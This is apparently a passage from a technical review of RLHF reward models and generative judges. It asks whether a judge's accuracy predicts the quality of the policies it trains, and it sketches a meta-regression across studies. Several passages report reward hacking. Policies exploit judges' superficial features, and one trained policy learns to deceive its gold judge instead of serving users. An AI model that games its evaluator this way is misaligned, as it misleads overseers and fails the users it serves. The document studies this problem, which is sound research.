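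Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that a reward model can train policies from a later model generation. The team used a 72-billion-parameter reward model built from Qwen2.5 to train Qwen3-based policies with GRPO, which has no value network. Two 8-billion-parameter policies gained 18 and 20 points on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The team limited this training to prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

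They also compared reward models of four sizes from the same family, using each to train an earlier 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 for the 7B reward model to 95.2 for the 72B one. The largest reward model produced the best policy on ArenaHard when the scoring corrected for style, and that policy scored about 3 points higher on a mathematics competition than the one trained with the 7B model. Coding scores differed by at most a point. Training with the smallest reward model tended to raise the scores it gave by making answers longer.

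Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually trained poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always train the best policy. Wang and colleagues think that differences between RewardBench scores above 90 mean little, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation matters more. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern in their PPO runs, where the benchmark could identify bad reward models but could not rank the good ones.

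With the 7B reward model, averaging the loss over whole answers and limiting extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps and raised the ArenaHard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72B reward model, a run without these measures or a KL penalty scored 91.0, against 90.0 for a run with all of them. This suggests that regularization helps a weak reward model more than a strong one, but the two tests used different policies, and the 7B test kept the KL penalty throughout. Training the same policy with each reward model, with and without the penalty, would show whether the KL budget itself changes how much a better reward model helps.

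## Generative judges with higher accuracy that train worse policies

Most of the reward models discussed so far output only a number. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes its evaluation as text. It reads a prompt with one or two answers and gives a verdict, such as "A" or a score from 0 to 9. An answer-only judge writes just the verdict, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first.

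Two studies from 2026 suggest that a judge's accuracy on fixed answer pairs can be a poor predictor of the quality of the policy it trains. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that two judges with almost equal accuracy had opposite effects on the same policy. Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges but usually trained worse policies.

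### From verdicts to rewards

RRM-32B, one of the two judges that Lai and colleagues compared, comes from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025). Its developers started from a Qwen model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then trained it with GRPO on answer pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

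The team also trained an answer-only judge from the same base model and data. RRM-32B was only slightly more accurate than this judge on RewardBench overall (91.2% vs. 90.4%). It did much better on mathematics and coding questions (98.3% vs. 90.9%), where a judge can work out the answer. It did worse on difficult chat comparisons (81.1% vs. 85.1%).

Policy gradient training needs a reward for each answer, but many judges only compare pairs. One solution is to compare each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and give +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Another is to compare the policy's answers to the same prompt with each other and convert their wins and losses into Elo ratings. Online DPO can use the pairwise verdicts directly.

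### Equal accuracy, opposite results

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on three sets of answer pairs. The last two columns show spurious correctness, their term for the share of a judge's correct verdicts that it justifies with the wrong reasons.

| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
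| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy, using PPO with the same settings. The judge compared the policy's answers with reference answers from another model, and answers much longer than the reference counted as losses. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and chat kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

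In the paper's example of spurious correctness, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer is comforting and the other is clinical. The judge correctly picks the comforting answer, but only because it has bullet points. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the judge gives both the right verdict and the right reason:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

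On HelpSteer3 this is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B.

Judges often reach correct verdicts for bad reasons because there are only two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often picked the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique, but rarely reached the correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. A judge that finds the right reason for half the pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

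RRM-32B seems to do more than guess, though. If a judge always gives the right verdict when it finds the right reason, the HelpSteer3 figures imply that RRM-32B was right on 64% of the pairs where it missed the reason, compared with 53% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's other reasons must therefore often coincide with quality on this test set. This is risky in training because a policy can learn to produce the superficial features behind those reasons without the quality.

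The measure relies heavily on Gemini-3-Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. It based the reference reasons on human reviewers' comments for HelpSteer3 and on the correct verdict alone for the other two sets. Its matching decisions agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases. But Gemini-3-Pro also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness as a judge on HelpSteer3, 5.6%, which may partly reflect agreement with its own writing.

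### A correlation from seven judges

Lai and colleagues report that the trained policies' average score correlates at 0.366 with the judges' HelpSteer3 accuracy and at 0.947 with their fidelity. The correlations appear to be based on only seven judges, RRM-32B and the six below. The team trained four of the six, rewarding two for correct verdicts alone and the other two only when both the verdict and the reasons were right.

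| Judge | Accuracy | Fidelity | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

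With seven independent judges, the 95% confidence interval is −0.53 to 0.88 for the correlation with accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for the correlation with fidelity. The contrast also depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the six judges in the table give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy then no longer looks nearly useless, though fidelity still has the higher correlation on the other two test sets as well (0.81 versus 0.66 and 0.92 versus 0.65).

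An average score of 54.8 for the policy trained with RRM-32B exactly reproduces five of the six published correlations (two measures on three test sets). That is slightly above the starting policy's 53.9, so the score may come from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse.

### Lineage as a rival explanation

All six judges in the table come from Qwen3, the policy's own family, while RRM-32B has a different lineage. So it is unclear whether RRM-32B trained a bad policy because of the reasons it gives for its judgments or because of the kind of lineage mismatch that hurt PPO in *RewardBench 2*.

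The model a judge is built from may also affect how often its correct verdicts are spurious. *RM-R1* (2025) presents two 32-billion-parameter judges, one built from a Qwen chat model and the other from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, as RRM-32B's base was. Lai and colleagues tested both on HelpSteer3 and found that 32.9% of the first judge's correct verdicts were spurious, compared with 50.7% of the second's.

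RRM-32B has trained other policies successfully. *Reward Reasoning Model* used GRPO with this judge to steadily improve a 7-billion-parameter policy on two sets of difficult knowledge questions. Like the judge, that policy was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the result fits the lineage explanation. The paper also used RRM-32B to label 80,000 answer pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO. That policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 18.3 to 55.4, slightly more than with labels from GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B had a different lineage from the judge, but DPO on a fixed set of pairs gave it little chance to exploit the judge's mistakes.

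The best evidence that reasons matter comes from two judges that Lai and colleagues built from Qwen3-8B with the same data and training settings. Their accuracy differs by at most 0.6 points on each test set, but the judge rewarded for its reasons as well as its verdicts trained a policy that averaged 59.7, against 57.6 for the other judge's policy. Lineage cannot explain this difference because both judges share a base model. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons used in training, so the reward for reasons also gave the judge information from a stronger model. That information may have improved the judge, whatever reasons it stated.

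The gain was also uneven. The policy did better on coding, on two chat benchmarks, and on one of two mathematics tests, where it scored 5.9 points higher. It scored more than 3 points lower on both instruction following and a test of long conversations.

### What happens to reasons during training

Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse while its accuracy rises. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge this way, and its spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. But the policy trained with this judge scored 59.4, slightly higher than the 59.1 of the policy trained with the original judge, so less faithful reasons did not always mean a worse policy.

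Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, saw the same decline using reasons written by people. They broke reviewers' comments into separate points and measured how many of them a judge found. Training on verdicts alone lowered this share from 25% to 21%. It also raised the share of the judge's stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. Adding a reward for matching people's reasons raised the share of points found to 37%. Similarly, when *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) removed a reward for agreement on individual criteria, the judge's reward for correct verdicts kept growing while that agreement collapsed.

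The judge that Wang and colleagues rewarded for its reasons also trained a better policy. That policy scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for the policy from the judge trained only on verdicts. But the judge rewarded for its reasons was also more accurate, by 2 points on one benchmark and 6 on another. So unlike the comparison between the two 8-billion-parameter judges, this result does not show that reasons matter beyond their effect on accuracy.

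### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

Raychev and colleagues studied creative writing. They used a gold evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on reader votes, to label about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. They trained the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning on the correct verdicts, and the reasoning judges through GRPO with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judge did on held-out human-written stories.

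The team then used the judges in online DPO. Each judge compared the policy's two stories in both orders, and the team dropped pairs where the judge contradicted itself. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons.

The table shows how far the policy trained with the answer-only judge was ahead at its highest rating.

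| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The less accurate, answer-only judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. Five intervals lie entirely above zero, but they reflect only the uncertainty from comparing a limited number of stories. They leave out variation between training runs because each setting has one run per judge.

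With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the lead grows steadily with the size of the policy. The intervals for the smallest and largest policies do not overlap, which suggests that the effect of this swap depends on the starting policy. The lead does not clearly change sign, because the interval for the smallest policy includes positive values. The lead has no steady pattern across judge sizes.

The best way to divide 12 billion parameters between judge and policy also depends on the type of judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge beat the reverse split by 132 points, measured by the average of each run's five best ratings. With reasoning judges, the larger judge and smaller policy did better by 86 points.

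### A lead that changes during training

One comparison reverses late in training. Raychev and colleagues trained one 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge trained on the gold labels, and another with the same judge before that training. The trained judge agreed with the gold evaluator on about 83% of pairs and the untrained one on 60%. The policy trained with the more accurate judge reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 but fell to 501 by step 460. The other policy was then at 542, its highest rating. The trained judge's rating of the first policy kept rising during this decline, which is the usual sign of overoptimization.

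Ten steps earlier, the policy trained with the better judge still led by 577 to 414. The reversal depends on a rating that jumped 128 points between two measurements, so it may be noise. The fall from 803 is much clearer. With answer-only judges, the trained judge's policy led throughout, peaking at 961 while the other policy peaked at 476.

Across the eight settings in the table, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the run, while those trained with answer-only judges lost 60. Comparing final policies instead of peaks would therefore add about 70 points to the average lead of the answer-only judges. The early peaks described earlier for larger policies occurred with a reasoning judge, whereas with an answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings than smaller ones.

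More training can also make a judge more accurate but worse for training policies. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and trained policies with the saved versions. The version from step 250, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the version from step 300, with 82.3%. The two versions share a base model, format and training recipe, so this comparison is narrower than the one between formats. Chen and colleagues also varied training time and found that the most accurate reward model did not train the best policy.

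The effect of the KL budget on the lead is unknown, because the sweep over the DPO coefficient used only an answer-only judge. In that sweep, weaker penalties generally gave better policies, though a coefficient of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. The judge's ratings and the gold ratings both improved as the penalty weakened, so there was no sign of the judge's score rising while gold reward fell.

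### Format or training method

The judges differed in training method as well as format, since the answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. Raychev and colleagues did fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter judge on reasoning written by a larger model, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, and they did not use it to train policies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, isolated the effect of output format by changing only the instructions to an untrained judge. The judge checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, then wrote a verdict alone, a critique followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by a critique. The team trained two small policies with each of two judges and tested them on four question sets, which gave 16 comparisons.

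Writing only the verdict gave a better result than writing a critique first in eight comparisons, a worse one in seven and the same in one. Most differences were small. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-20B, is a reasoning model and may reason before writing in any format, but the results for the other judge are just as evenly split. So, at least with untrained judges, format alone does not produce the consistent advantage that Raychev and colleagues found.

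Judges did best in 12 of the 16 comparisons when asked for the verdict first and the critique second. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can be misled by its own mistaken critique when the critique comes first. That doesn't explain why asking for the verdict and then a critique also beat asking for a verdict alone in most cases, because a critique written afterward cannot change the verdict. The request for a critique may itself affect how the judge decides.

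They also found that asking GPT-OSS-20B to score each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of judging it true or false, lowered its accuracy in all four settings tested but produced a better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scale left fewer ties among the eight answers in each GRPO group, so the policy could learn from more of the groups.

### A gold judge of the same kind

Raychev and colleagues used an answer-only judge as their gold evaluator. It came from the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges and had the same kind of training as the answer-only ones. If judges of this kind share mistakes, a policy that learns to exploit one will also score well with the gold evaluator.

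The team checked this with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which compared stories from policies at their peak gold ratings. It preferred the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which the team calls inconclusive. The result is still well short of what the gold ratings imply:

| Judge size (4B policy) | Wins expected from the gold lead | Wins according to Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
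| 4B | 27 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| 14B | 33 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

In both rows, the expected number is outside the 95% interval around the observed one. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing each policy at its highest gold rating, since chance inflates the maximum. Qwen3-235B also followed different instructions. It is another answer-only Qwen3 model, so a judge from a different family might disagree even more. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line. Human readers might well object to that, but a judge that compares one pair at a time can't detect repetition across prompts.

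In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and got the opposite ranking of formats. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used these judges to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Some of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. The table shows agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

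| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Falls |
| Answer-only, 14B, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitates gold reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitates gold reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Falls |

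Agreement does not separate the successful judges from the failures, since the judge with the highest agreement failed and one with nearly the lowest succeeded. KL penalties of up to 0.1 did not prevent the fall with the 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. The successful judges all learned the gold judge's reasoning. In the creative writing study, the gold evaluator wrote no reasoning for the reasoning judges to copy, and they learned by reinforcement learning alone. The two studies therefore agree about reasoning judges trained that way.

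Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful policy and found that it had earned its high gold rewards by learning to deceive the gold judge instead of doing what users asked. The same outputs scored highly on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The smaller judges had evidently inherited the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy trained against them learned to exploit both the smaller judges and the gold judge.

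In each study, the judges that most resembled the gold judge produced the highest gold reward. Gao and colleagues warned about this problem of shared mistakes, and it may determine which kind of judge appears better here. To find out which format trains better policies, someone would have to train both kinds of judge on the same human labels and have people compare the resulting policies.

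## Combining the published experiments in one analysis

Ten of the studies described so far compared policies that learned from, or were selected by, several reward models or judges. Each used a different setup:

| Study | Optimizer | KL setting | Starting policy | Prompts | How accuracy varied | Gold reward | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-n, PPO | Mostly no penalty | GPT-3 family, two sizes | General instructions | Size, amount of data | 6B reward model | A curve per reward model |
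| Chen and colleagues | PPO | 0.3, stop at 20 nats | T5, three sizes | QA-Feedback | Training steps | More accurate reward models | One seed each |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280, PPO | No penalty in main runs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | RewardBench | Flipped labels | Each reward model in turn | 10 per optimizer |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO on fixed pairs | Same for all | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8,000 mixed prompts | Public reward models | Human votes | 9 |
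| Ivison and colleagues | Best-of-16, PPO | 0.05 or 0.0325 | Tulu 2 13B | UltraFeedback and others | Size, data | Test suites | 4 reward models |
| Razin and colleagues | RLOO, some GRPO | 0.05 | Pythia and Llama 3.2, 1–3B | UltraFeedback | Source of answers, public reward models | ArmoRM | 6 reward models with one policy, 4 with six |
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16, PPO | 0.05, some 0.0325 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 preference data | Lineage, data, flipped labels | Test suites | 17 with PPO |
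| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 0.01 | Four policies, 1–3B | UltraFeedback | Public reward models | ArmoRM | 156 |
| Lai and colleagues | PPO | Same for all | Qwen3-8B | Same for all | Judge's base model and training | Test suites | 7 |
| Raychev and colleagues | Online DPO | Mostly 0.02 | Qwen3, 0.6–8B | Creative writing | Judge's format, size and training | 32B judge | 16 in main comparison |

Most of the studies that included very inaccurate reward models found that these models train bad policies. Results differ over the rest of the accuracy range. Policies improved with accuracy in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, hardly changed with accuracy among the matched reward models of Malik and colleagues, and were best at moderate accuracy in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

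Nobody seems to have combined these results in one analysis. Searches of preprints turn up only individual studies.

The experiments in the table are hard to combine because the optimizer varies along with other features. Both RLOO studies used UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM as the gold reward and policies of at most 3 billion parameters, and no PPO study shares all three features. A difference in results between the RLOO and PPO studies could therefore come from the optimizer, the policy, the prompts or the gold reward. Online DPO has the same problem because it appears only with creative writing and Qwen3 models.

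Suppose ten more points of accuracy raise the gain by 2 in studies that use best-of-n with a tight budget, and lower it by 1 in studies that use PPO with a loose budget. The change of −3 could come entirely from the optimizer, entirely from the budget, or from a mix such as −8 from one and +5 from the other. Adding more studies of the same two kinds would not separate the two effects.

The same problem can occur within a study. Raychev and colleagues fitted a regression to their 16 main runs, and judge size, policy size and judge format together accounted for 95.2% of the variation in gold ratings. In that fit, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gold rating 136 points higher for answer-only judges and 116 points higher for reasoning judges. But they varied the judge's size only with a 4-billion-parameter policy, and the policy's size only with a 4-billion-parameter judge, so their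 data cannot show whether a larger judge helps a larger policy more.

### Setting up the regression

A multilevel meta-regression compares results across studies while allowing for the fact that runs from the same study have a lot in common.

The combined analysis should count each trained policy as one result, rather than each pair of reward models. The study by Wen and colleagues therefore supplies ten results per optimizer instead of 90.

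The treatment is accuracy, which would ideally be measured on the same prompts and answers for every reward model. Published accuracies are not interchangeable. Shang and colleagues measured 13 reward models on UltraFeedback and on *RewardBench 2*, both times using ArmoRM's ranking of the answers as the correct one. The correlation between the two sets of accuracies, calculated here from their results, is only 0.45, and it falls to 0.14 without the weakest reward model.

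The outcome is the gain from training, which needs a common scale because its size varies between policies. With most reward models, gold reward rose by about 2.2 for the Qwen3 policy in that study and by about 0.3 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The normalised drop ratio of Wen and colleagues divides each gain by the gain from training on the gold reward. However, nobody can train directly on human votes, and policies trained on ArmoRM improve so slowly that some reward models would score above 1 early in training. A cruder method divides by the largest gain that any reward model produced in the same setting, but the result then depends on which reward models the researchers tried.

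The next step is to code the moderators as numbers. The optimizer could be coded as 0 for best-of-n and 1 for policy gradient, and the prompts as 0 if the reward model was trained on them and 1 if it was not. The starting policy has to be represented by a measurable property, such as its size or its success rate on the prompts.

The KL coefficient needs to be divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, because the strength of the penalty depends on their size. Shang and colleagues rescale rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and use a coefficient of 0.01. Chen and colleagues use 0.3, and their settings suggest a standard deviation of 0.3 for the completeness reward. If so, their penalty is 100 times as strong relative to the rewards, although the coefficient is only 30 times as large. The KL divergence a run reaches cannot serve as a moderator, because it partly results from the reward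 model.

With these pieces, the model for one run is

$$G = \alpha_{\text{setting}} + \left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 O + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 S + \beta_4 K + u_{\text{study}}\right) A + w_{\text{reward model}} + e$$

where $G$ is the normalised gain and $A$ is accuracy, in tens of points above the average for the reward models in that setting. $O$, $P$, $S$ and $K$ are the optimizer, prompts, starting policy and KL budget. The expression in parentheses is the accuracy slope, which is how much the gain rises with ten more points of accuracy. If $\beta_0$ is 0.20 and $\beta_1$ is −0.25, the slope is 0.20 under best-of-n and −0.05 under policy gradient, with the other moderators at zero.

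Each setting has its own $\alpha$, so a reward model is not rated higher just because the policy in its setting was easy to improve. The term $u$ lets the slope differ between studies for reasons the moderators don't capture. The term $w$ covers everything apart from accuracy that makes a reward model better or worse for training a policy, and $e$ is the remaining variation between runs.

Estimating $w$ requires reward models that appear in several settings, and some do. Shang and colleagues included one that Malik and colleagues had built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was the most accurate of the 13 reward models on *RewardBench 2* prompts, but it ranked joint tenth, twelfth, thirteenth and eleventh for the gain it gave the four policies. Two of those policies were Llama 3.2 models, which are closely related to its base model. This is a hint that a mismatch with the Tulu policy was not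 the only reason the Llama-based reward models did poorly in PPO, though the optimizer and gold reward also differed.

### Comparisons within and between studies

Subtracting each setting's average accuracy matters because a relationship between studies can have the opposite sign to the relationship within them. Take two invented studies, each with two reward models:

| Study | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
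| 1, weak policy | 70% | 3 |
| 1, weak policy | 80% | 2 |
| 2, strong policy | 80% | 8 |
| 2, strong policy | 90% | 7 |

Within each study, the gain falls by 1 when accuracy rises by ten percentage points. But the average gain is 5 higher in the study with more accurate reward models, rising from 2.5 at 75% accuracy to 7.5 at 85%. A line fitted to all four results rises by 2 per ten percentage points. Statisticians call this mismatch ecological bias, and it arises here because the lab with the better policy also had the better reward models.

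Moderators that differ only between studies have the same problem. A study that runs both optimizers on the same reward models gives better evidence, so the regression should estimate within-study and between-study differences separately and rely on the within-study estimates.

The optimizer is the factor with the most evidence from comparisons within a single study. Gao et al., Wen et al., Ivison et al. and Malik et al. each compared best-of-n with PPO. Several teams varied the starting policy, but few varied the prompts or the KL budget along with the reward model.

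*Helping or Herding?* (2023) is useful for the budget. It trained policies with groups of reward models in three sizes, at several KL coefficients. These are the gold rewards for helpfulness when training used the average score of each group:

| KL coefficient | Small | Medium | Large | Large minus small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.764 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 1.497 | 1.591 | 1.652 | 0.155 |
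| 0.05 | 1.503 | 2.089 | 2.148 | 0.645 |
| 0.025 | 0.041 | 2.204 | 2.476 | 2.435 |

The larger reward models always did better, but their advantage was 25 times as large at the loosest setting as at the tightest, so the KL budget strongly moderated the effect of reward model size. Most of the change comes from the collapse of the policy trained with small reward models at 0.025, which a linear term for the budget would fit poorly. Size is also only a proxy for accuracy, because larger reward models may differ in other ways that matter under weak penalties.

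### Accuracy slopes in one study

Shang and colleagues published enough detail to calculate the accuracy slope in six settings. The first three columns of numbers below show the change in gold reward for ten more points of accuracy, that change as a share of the largest gain in the setting, and that share's standard error. The last two columns leave out internlm2-1.8b-reward, the reward model that ruined two of the four policies.

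| Setting | Slope, all 13 reward models | Slope, without internlm2 | Share of largest gain, without internlm2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.017 | +0.024 | +6% (± 11) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.019 | −0.024 | −9% (± 8) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.156 | +0.135 | +6% (± 3) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.200 | +0.016 | +3% (± 7) |
| Same policy, WildChat prompts | +0.325 | −0.049 | −12% (± 4) |
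| Same policy, different gold reward | +0.610 | +0.108 | +20% (± 4) |

In three of the six rows, one reward model determines the sign of the slope. On UltraFeedback prompts, internlm2-1.8b-reward has slightly above-average accuracy, but training with it severely degrades Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so higher accuracy appears to produce worse policies. On WildChat, a set of prompts from real conversations, its accuracy is among the lowest and training with it again gives poor results, so higher accuracy appears to produce better policies. A pooled analysis that used only the slopes would attribute a strong effect to the prompts, even though the slopes differ mainly because this reward model's accuracy changed relative to the others.

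Normalising also removes a difference between policies that would otherwise look like moderation. Excluding internlm2-1.8b-reward, the raw slope for the Qwen3 policy is almost six times that for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but each slope is about 6% of that policy's largest gain.

### Leftover heterogeneity

Even if accuracy had the same effect everywhere, estimated slopes would differ by chance. The usual check is to divide each slope's distance from the weighted average by its standard error, square the results and add them up. For the four policies on UltraFeedback, excluding internlm2-1.8b-reward, the total is 2.7. Chance alone would give about 3, so these slopes show no sign that the starting policy changes the effect of accuracy. The check is rough because all four slopes use the same reward models, so their errors are related.

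With internlm2-1.8b-reward included, the policies clearly respond differently, but to something about this reward model that its accuracy does not measure. The moderators in the regression do not explain that variation, so it remains as residual heterogeneity. Such heterogeneity can come from an unmeasured moderator, such as the length of training. It can also arise because equally accurate reward models make different mistakes, and then no description of the setting would remove it.

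The standard deviation of the true slopes, usually written $\tau$, matters to a developer because it affects how far the slope in a new study is likely to be from the average. Suppose the average slope is +1 with a standard error of 0.3, and $\tau$ is 1.5. The average is clearly positive, but the slope in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to +4. If adding the optimizer to the regression cut $\tau$ to 0.5, the optimizer would account for 89% of the variance in true slopes, since $1 - 0.5^2/1.5^2 = 0.89$.

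Ten studies are too few to estimate $\tau$ well. Even if each study's slope were known exactly, an estimate of 1.5 would have a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.7. A drop in the estimate after adding a moderator could therefore easily be due to chance.

### Shared gold rewards, narrow ranges and selective publication

The last row of the table of slopes uses a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the gold reward instead of ArmoRM. Without internlm2-1.8b-reward, the correlation between accuracy and gain is 0.15 under ArmoRM and 0.83 under the Skywork model. Five of the 12 remaining reward models belong to the same Skywork series. Policies trained with these five have an average gain of 0.51 under the Skywork gold reward, compared with 0.42 for the others. Under ArmoRM, they do slightly worse than the others. When a reward model shares the gold model's preferences, both its accuracy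 and its policy's gold reward go up, which makes accuracy look more useful than it may be to people.

A pooled analysis would have the same problem, because both RLOO studies rely on ArmoRM. The studies also share prompts and some reward models, including GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and RM-Gemma-2B, so together they provide less evidence than two independent studies would. Gold rewards also differ from other judges' ratings. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 13 gains under ArmoRM correlate at 0.54 with win rates judged by a GPT model.

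When the reward models in a study have similar accuracies, the correlation between accuracy and gain can be weak even if accuracy has a real effect. The 13 accuracies on UltraFeedback have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the judges that Lai and colleagues compared on HelpSteer3 all have accuracies between 72.9% and 76.3%. If the correlation is 0.6 among reward models whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, it falls to 0.19 when the standard deviation is 2.6 points and the slope and noise stay the same. Correlations from two studies may therefore differ only because the studies used different reward models.

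Measurement error has a similar effect. Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If those errors were independent, 45% of the variance in measured accuracy would be noise, and the estimated slope would be 55% of the true one. The slope probably shrinks less than that, because every reward model was tested on the same prompts and some of the error cancels out.

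Researchers may also be more likely to publish surprising results. With 17 runs, a correlation must exceed 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3 and researchers publish only significant results, every published positive correlation will be at least 1.6 times the true value.

Researchers in this field have incentives to report results in both directions. A finding that accuracy does not matter is newsworthy, while a team with a new benchmark or measure wants to show that it predicts training results. Frick, Malik, Lai, Shang and Ma, each with colleagues, proposed one. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark's correlation with trained policies as significantly higher than that of other benchmarks, based on six reward models. The standard tests for missing studies look for a lopsided pattern of results and have little power with ten studies.

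The best remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to their analysis before seeing the results. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) does this in a study of faulty automatic checkers. It labels exploratory results and keeps them separate from the planned ones. It also calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that it doesn't count related answers as independent evidence. Publishing every run, as Malik and Shang and their colleagues did, also helps, because it lets others check how much the results depend on one reward model.

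### How many runs it takes

With 17 runs, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.68. An accurate reward model could be harmful, useless or very helpful. The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, which makes the error in a correlation approximately normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.31, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{17-3}} = 0.27$$

The interval for $z$ is $0.31 \pm 0.52$, which converts back to correlations from −0.21 to 0.68. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability requires about 85 runs.

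Detecting a moderator takes more runs than detecting a correlation. If the correlation is 0.6 under one optimizer and 0.3 under another, an experimenter needs about 110 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 17 runs each, the chance is about 17%, so a study of that size would usually miss even this large a difference.

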